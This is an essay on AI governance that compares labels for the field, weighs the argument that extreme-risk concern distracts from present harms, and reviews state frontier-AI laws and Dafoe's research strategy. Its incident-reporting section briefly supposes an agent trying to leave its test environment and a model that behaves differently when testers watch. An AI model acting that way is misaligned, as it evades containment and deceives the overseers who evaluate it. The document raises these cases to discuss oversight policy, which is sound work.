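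### Four names for the field

People who study and try to influence the most consequential AI have called their field long-term, longtermist, transformative or advanced AI governance. One way to compare these labels is by what each would require of a lawyer's draft limit on police use of face recognition.

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* defines longtermist AI governance as work motivated by concern for AI's very long-term impacts, and says it overlaps significantly with efforts to govern transformative AI. The lawyer's draft fits this definition if the lawyer wrote it out of concern for the distant future, for example to prevent a dictatorship that might never end, but not if the lawyer only wants to protect people at next month's protest.

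The appendix to the LawAI review of concepts defines transformative AI governance as covering long-term AI, any earlier AI that could affect the long-term future, and governance at any date that could have such an effect. The lawyer's work on face recognition therefore counts if this use of the technology could affect the long-term future, whatever the lawyer's reasons. The AI doesn't have to be transformative in Karnofsky's sense or pass any of the tests in the table. The term is confusing because it covers more than the governance of transformative AI.

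The same appendix defines "long-term AI governance" in exactly the same words, so the lawyer's draft would count under both labels or neither.

Maas settled on the label "advanced AI governance" in 2023. LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a companion review of the field's research, defines the field by its aim, which is to help the world choose what role advanced AI will play and manage the transition. The definition covers "existing and future AI systems". The review also includes research on present systems by people with no interest in advanced AI, and histories of other technologies, if they offer useful lessons.

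The vocabulary has been unsettled even in Maas's own titles. In July 2022, *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance* (Maas, 2022) introduced a series on what the field should do. A later copy of the same post is titled *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, although its text still refers to the "Long-term AI Governance community". In May 2023 Maas had a draft literature review with "Transformative AI Governance" in its title, but by November the published reviews used "advanced" instead.

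The definitions changed less than the titles. In *Components of Strategic Clarity*, the second post of the 2022 series, Maas defined long-term AI governance as the study and shaping of the norms, laws and institutions that affect existing and future AI, "in ways that positively shape societal outcomes into the long-term future". The 2023 definition of advanced AI governance keeps nearly all of this but replaces the quoted ending with the aim of choosing AI's role and managing the transition, so someone with no view about the distant future could accept it.

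### The argument for including present systems

The case for the transformative framing has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What matters for this field is AI's effect on the long-term future.
2. Some AI systems in use now could have such an effect.
3. So the field should include the governance of those systems.

The first premise is a value judgment, and many people who work on AI governance would reject it. One of the 15 "strategic perspectives" listed in Maas's 2022 series is "Skeptical", and its supporters may hold that long-term impacts should not take ethical priority. The premise is easier to accept as a description of one field's subject than as a claim about what matters most, because people can work on one problem without believing that others are unimportant.

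There is better evidence for the second premise. *A survey of the potential long-term impacts of AI*, co-written by Jess Whittlestone, finds that AI could have lasting effects on science, cooperation, power, values, and "epistemics", meaning how people form beliefs. Surveillance is probably the clearest case with present technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote in 2019 that widespread surveillance was already possible with enough money, and that it could permanently change how well authoritarian governments suppress dissent. They added that the outcome depends more on politics than on technology, which helps the argument because it means governance could influence the outcome.

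The conclusion covers only systems that could have lasting effects, not everything now on the market. It also depends on an unstated premise, that people can tell which actions would make those effects better. Some supporters of the Skeptical perspective deny this because they think the future is too uncertain for anyone to shape reliably. If they are right, the people who write a rule on face recognition might change the next century with no idea whether they are making it better or worse.

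Maas's other perspectives include three ways of regulating under this uncertainty. "Anticipatory" regulation sets rules now for future transformative AI. "Path-setting" regulation governs today's AI to create good precedents, and applies the argument most directly. "Adaptation-enabling" regulation is meant to keep new institutions flexible, which requires less foresight than the other two.

In a comment below the post, Maas tentatively favoured a mix that included path-setting and flexible institutions along with more research. If transformative AI looked very close and alignment looked reasonably likely to succeed, Maas would shift towards anticipatory rules and an all-out technical effort on the first AGI. If alignment looked very unlikely to succeed, Maas would prioritise delaying such AI or never building it. So even someone who thinks the field should include present systems might give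 them much less attention when time is short.

### Objections to the label

Nobody can observe a system's effect on the long-term future when deciding whether to govern it. Supporters of the definition can answer that a field needs a looser boundary than a statute does. Researchers could use "could affect the long-term future" to choose what to study, and legislators could use capabilities or other observable features to decide what to regulate. This works for legislation, but research funders still have to decide whether a project on chatbots for teenagers, for example, belongs in the field, and reasonable people could disagree about that indefinitely.

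The criterion may also let in almost everything. Biased lending could reduce what three generations of a family inherit, and a recommendation system could change an election whose winner starts a war. One reply is to require that the effects be broad and practically irreversible, not merely possible, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do for AI itself. That would exclude the AI equivalent of the QWERTY keyboard. It would not clearly exclude the lending model, because even if the bank corrects the model and the government compensates families, nobody can give people back the years they spent poor. Another reply is that a broad field does no harm if its members rank the issues inside it. This seems right, but then members would use the ranking to choose their work, and the label would contribute little.

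The complaint that "transformative" merely renames "long-term" is the hardest to answer. Maas's appendix gives the two fields the same definition, which was originally written for "long-term AI governance". The old label therefore already covered present systems, even though covering them looks like the new label's main advantage.

Defenders of the name "transformative AI governance" can still argue that names affect what people expect. "Long-term" suggests a distant problem, which is misleading if a disaster might come within a few years, and people who hear it may assume that the field ignores current AI. "Transformative" gives neither impression, but, as Muehlhauser described, people who hear it tend to think of something like a fourth industrial revolution. No one seems to have tested whether this misunderstanding about the scale of the change does more damage than the one about its timing.

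### Current use and competing terms

Some writers still use the label unchanged. *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance* proposes a shared list of priorities for governments, with three main goals and nine subgoals, modelled on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Winter and Bullock write about governing "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but call their work "an essay on AI governance". They assume a real possibility of such AI within about ten years, and they want governments to build expertise and legal powers now without yet imposing heavy rules. Their proposals include protection for whistleblowers, reporting requirements and the capacity to test models before release. These would begin with today's companies and models, so the essay fits the broad definition of the field even though it is aimed at future systems.

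Maas now uses a wider term, "global AI governance", in the title of his 2025 book. LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* presents the book of the same name, which covers how AI changes society and international law, and how the institutions that govern AI are changing. The word "transformative" still appears in the description of the book's subject, "a future of transformative technological change". *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas’ Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2026) emphasises the book's picture of many overlapping institutions with no single one in charge.

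"Frontier AI" is a strong alternative term when the concern is the most capable models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses it. The term is easier to apply than "transformative" because people can compare models today, but the frontier moves. A model that was dangerous when it led the field is still dangerous after better ones appear, yet a rule limited to the frontier might no longer cover it.

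Other scholars define their field by where governance happens. Furendal and Lundgren (2026), in *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cover efforts to shape AI through cross-border cooperation and regulation. They define AI broadly, as computer systems that can do tasks that typically require human intelligence, so an international standard for credit models would belong in their field even if the models had no effect on the distant future.

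## Do present harms and extreme risks compete for attention?

Disputes over the field's name would matter less if nobody feared losing money and attention to the other side. Many people who work on biased lending or deepfake pornography do fear this. Their complaint, often called the distraction argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are scarce.
2. Concern about extreme risks takes them away from present harms.
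3. Present harms are more certain, and they fall mostly on people who are already disadvantaged.
4. So present harms should come first.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies versions of the argument that extreme risks draw attention away from present harms in a 2023 *Nature* editorial and in remarks by the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell. Mitchell said in 2024 that focusing on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

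The premises compare harms by certainty and fairness but not by size. People who put extreme risks first start from the idea that an unlikely harm to billions of people might deserve more effort than a near-certain harm to thousands. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so even a 1% chance of it amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and longtermists would also count future generations. On this view, work that reduced the risk even slightly would do more good than almost anything else.

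Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, don't think the chance of AI destroying humanity is small. In the critical article *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) reads their book and the scenario "AI 2027" as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

Expected deaths measure how bad a problem is, though, not how much a particular project would achieve. A research grant saves nobody if it has no effect on the risk of extinction, however many people extinction would kill.

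The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch holds a position between the two arguments. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but reject artificial general intelligence as the sole focus. They object that people who treat such AI as inevitable forget that societies could decide what to build. They also think longtermists' calculations present personal guesses as if they were measurements. In such a calculation, a 1% chance multiplied by an almost endless number of future people will always outweigh any violation of a living person's rights. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two outlooks stay at odds because "one framework is designed to override the other".

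That is a good objection to anyone who ranks all problems by expected value over the whole future. It is much weaker against Christiano, because the takeover he fears could come within three years and would harm people alive today.

### Headlines, experts and money

Whether concern about extreme risks takes attention away from present harms is an empirical question. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this question with three online survey experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

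Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

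The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential headlines, first test | Effect in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February), significant | +0.12, not significant |
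| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May), just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

The significance results here are corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. The only sign of distraction was the drop in perceived impact in the May study, which the larger June study did not replicate. Participants in June also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

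The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but they can't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a legislature has limited time and must choose which bills to pass. And the experiments measured public concern, not funding or legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the question of agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention.

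Campaigners worry that messages about extinction do not mobilise the public for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue this, and add that concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction competes only weakly with present harms for the public's attention.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three of 24 kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Neither present harms nor extreme risks dominated the top three. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%.

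There is less evidence about money. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. This reduced funding for work on present harms only if some of the money would otherwise have gone there, and Open Philanthropy might have spent it on pandemics or malaria instead. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics organisations and steady or growing public interest in their subject, and judge the distraction claims "largely unsupported". They accept that there are some trade-offs. Removing bias from a data set, for example, may not reduce existential risk, so a team with one budget has to choose between them. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so sceptical readers may want an independent assessment.

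### Three states that passed both kinds of law

Competition for legislative time is easier to check, at least roughly. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. If extreme risks crowd out everyday ones, we would expect these states to have neglected the everyday ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. According to the United States Studies Centre, the law requires developers to publish their safety practices and report severe incidents, and it strengthens protection for whistleblowers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025) lists other bills he signed that season, which cover companion chatbots, deepfake pornography, chatbots that pose as health professionals, and the use of AI by police.

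Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that he shared the sponsor's concerns but found the rules too broad. He also vetoed a chatbot bill with more substantial limits, according to the privacy group EPIC. In 2026 he signed a No Robo Bosses Act, which Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, describes as the country's first ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) reports that he also approved limits on AI in patient care.

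New York followed a similar pattern. Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, within about two weeks of three other AI bills. The other three cover artificial performers in advertisements, digital replicas of dead performers, and automated decisions by government agencies. Earlier in 2025, the state had passed laws on companion chatbots and algorithmic pricing.

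Illinois regulated everyday uses of AI before it regulated frontier AI. Chambana Today's *New Illinois laws bring major changes for workers, consumers, and businesses* reports that since January 2026 employers may not use AI tools that produce discriminatory outcomes. Bishop's (2025) *Pritzker signs 124 bill impacting Chicago pensions, AI, buses, bicycles and more* mentions a law on AI in mental health therapy. The frontier law, SB 315, followed in July 2026. It passed both chambers nearly unanimously, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*.

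This record is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the distraction argument, in which fear of extinction stops lawmakers from acting on ordinary harms. A weaker version, in which that fear only reduces what they do, could still be true. Nobody knows what the three legislatures would have passed without the frontier bills, and a count of laws doesn't measure how strict they are or whether anyone enforces them. States that pass frontier laws may also just be more willing to regulate technology in general, so a better test would compare them with similar states that considered no frontier bill.

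The vetoes suggest that both causes may face the same opposition, since worries about burdening business have now counted against bills of both kinds. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. The technology industry had complained that the health privacy bill Hochul vetoed was unworkable. Governors' stated reasons aren't always their real ones, however.

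### Dafoe's case for a broad field

The distraction argument treats present harms and extreme risks as separate claims on one budget. In a 2020 essay written mainly for longtermists, Dafoe argued that the two are often connected, and that people worried about extreme risks should therefore study a great deal of ordinary politics and economics. The essay distinguishes three ways of picturing advanced AI:

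- The superintelligence perspective imagines one or a few AI agents with abilities vastly greater than those of humans. The main task is to keep such an agent safe and aligned, which is harder if its developers are racing one another.
- The AI ecology perspective imagines many different systems around the world, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Humans could lose their economic place without any single system taking over.
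- The general purpose technology perspective compares AI to steam power or electricity. Even mundane AI could lower workers' share of income, make surveillance cheap or shift military power.

These views of AI's future can all be partly right, but they lead to different work. Someone who expects a superintelligent agent soon should concentrate on the few laboratories likely to build it, while someone who expects AI to be more like electricity also has to understand labour markets, competition law and armies.

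The choice of perspective also affects which causes of harm people notice. Misuse means using AI unethically, as when a lender sets up a model to exclude a minority. An accident is an unintended harm that the developers could in principle have foreseen, as when a model learns prejudices from old loan records. Someone could have prevented either kind of harm by being more careful or better motivated.

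Structural risk is harm that comes from how a technology changes incentives and institutions, with no single person or group at fault. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, new kinds of offensive warfare and climate change. If every bank buys a similar lending model because its rivals have, they may all refuse the same people, although no bank intended this.

Structural changes can affect human survival indirectly. Dafoe uses the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for anything that raises existential risk in this way, and compares such factors to smoking. A policy that reduces smoking may prevent more cancer deaths than an investment in chemotherapy.

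AI could undermine nuclear stability, for example, without superintelligence or a malicious developer. Deterrence works partly because each side expects the other's hidden submarines and mobile launchers to survive a surprise attack and strike back. Suppose AI gets much better at finding them in satellite images and undersea sensor data. A country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike then has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to move earlier still. These pressures could arise even if each country had bought its sensors for defence. Autonomous weapons could also escalate the fighting before leaders understood what was happening.

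*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) extends the idea to the social and political effects of existing AI. Loi and colleagues describe a similar path, in which human rights abuses weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against an existential threat. They criticise longtermists for neglecting this path, but Dafoe's essay is a counterexample, as it discusses polarisation, inequality and authoritarian surveillance at some length. All three works make the connection plausible, but none estimates how much a given present harm adds to existential risk.

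Dafoe recommends a varied portfolio of work because nobody knows which perspective will prove most useful. He argues that the field should become a "Metropolis" with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island".

A Metropolis, which gives every field some weight, makes priorities harder to set, as Dafoe admits. An Island of people who think only superintelligence matters can ignore most of social science. In a Metropolis, somebody has to decide whether the next grant goes to submarine detection or to competition law, and with some ingenuity almost any social problem can be made to look like a risk factor. The essay offers no method for choosing beyond continued deliberation.

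### Preparing for decisions nobody can foresee

Dafoe also thinks that research does good by producing assets that improve important decisions about AI. Those decisions will eventually be made by someone, perhaps a general, a chief executive or a head of state. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also competent advisers, a shared understanding of the risks, and the credibility and contacts that get an expert a hearing.

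Under what Dafoe calls the product model, research is valuable mainly for its written answer. This model suits vaccine research, where everyone knows what the result should be. For AI governance, Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value lies outside the written product, in training researchers, giving thoughtful people authority and enlarging the field. He estimates a lower share for AI safety, though still more than half.

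Dafoe's analogy is the attempt to control nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race in advance. But no one writing a plan then could have foreseen the negotiations of 1945 and 1946, which depended on Soviet espionage, American public opinion and the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe concludes that a blueprint for international control of AI drafted many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", but that people who have tried to write one will be better prepared.

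The 80% figure is a judgment not based on data, which would be hard to collect. Dafoe worked in a research centre that trained people for this field, which makes his view better informed but also convenient for him. The nuclear case is mixed evidence too. Highly able scientists were available in 1946, but international control still failed. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which Dafoe calls the most serious plan of the time, was a written product.

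A later episode fits the theory better. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences built links with American officials and Soviet colleagues. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) credits them with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. Contacts and credibility mattered a great deal, but so did agreement on a concrete policy.

Dafoe accepts in a footnote that written answers become more valuable as a problem comes into focus, becomes urgent and demands a written solution. Some problems have reached that point. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that SB 315 takes effect in January 2027 and is the first law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Somebody has to write down what the auditors should check, and an adviser who has good contacts but no draft will be of limited use. If Guterres's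 one-year timetable holds, diplomats will soon need treaty language too. Military AI agreements between great powers are probably still closer to Dafoe's description, since their terms will depend on bargains that nobody can predict. Dafoe fairly adds in the footnote that experts who help draft a rule also bring knowledge they never write down, which applies even to the audits.

### Agreeing on a law but not on the reasons

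Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave each side reasons to value the other's work. Stix and Maas ask only that the two sides support the same decisions, even if they disagree about why. They call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying dispute won't end soon and a practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one example. For AI, they suggest similar agreements on disinformation, military uses and norms for publishing risky research.

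Incident reporting is a promising candidate for a policy that people focused on present harms and people focused on extreme risks could both support. A bill might require AI companies to report serious incidents to a state agency within 72 hours, the deadline that Hoodline's *New York Sets AI Safety Standard* (2025) gives for the RAISE Act. A civil rights lawyer and an AI safety researcher could both support such a bill without agreeing about extinction or justice. The lawyer would support it because people harmed by AI need a record of what happened, and the researcher because small failures may give warning of a catastrophic one.

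The two sides conflict over how to define "serious". Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the Illinois reporting standards as covering large-scale harms, such as help with building weapons or committing cyberattacks. A lending model that wrongly refused thousands of people would not fit that description, so the lawyer would have campaigned for a law that does not help their clients. The researcher also wants reports of near misses, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed. Companies will disclose near misses more freely if the reports stay confidential, but the lawyer wants them published so that victims can sue.

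Stix and Maas anticipate this sort of problem. Such agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out their limits in advance. Vague wording can also hide a real conflict, and a hasty deal on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy.

California has avoided part of the conflict by keeping two reporting systems. Frontier developers report severe incidents under SB 53, while companion chatbot platforms must tell the Department of Public Health how often they referred users to crisis services. People concerned with extreme risks and people concerned with present harms each get the data they care about most. But an official who sees only one set of reports may miss a connection, for instance if a model that encourages self-harm also behaves differently when testers are watching.

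A single system would make such connections easier to spot, but its staff would have to choose between investigating a thousand complaints about loans and one strange result from a laboratory. Stix and Maas advise tying any agreement to specific, actionable policies. For the reporting bill, that means settling who must report what, and who may read the reports, before either side endorses the text, even if the bill loses some support.
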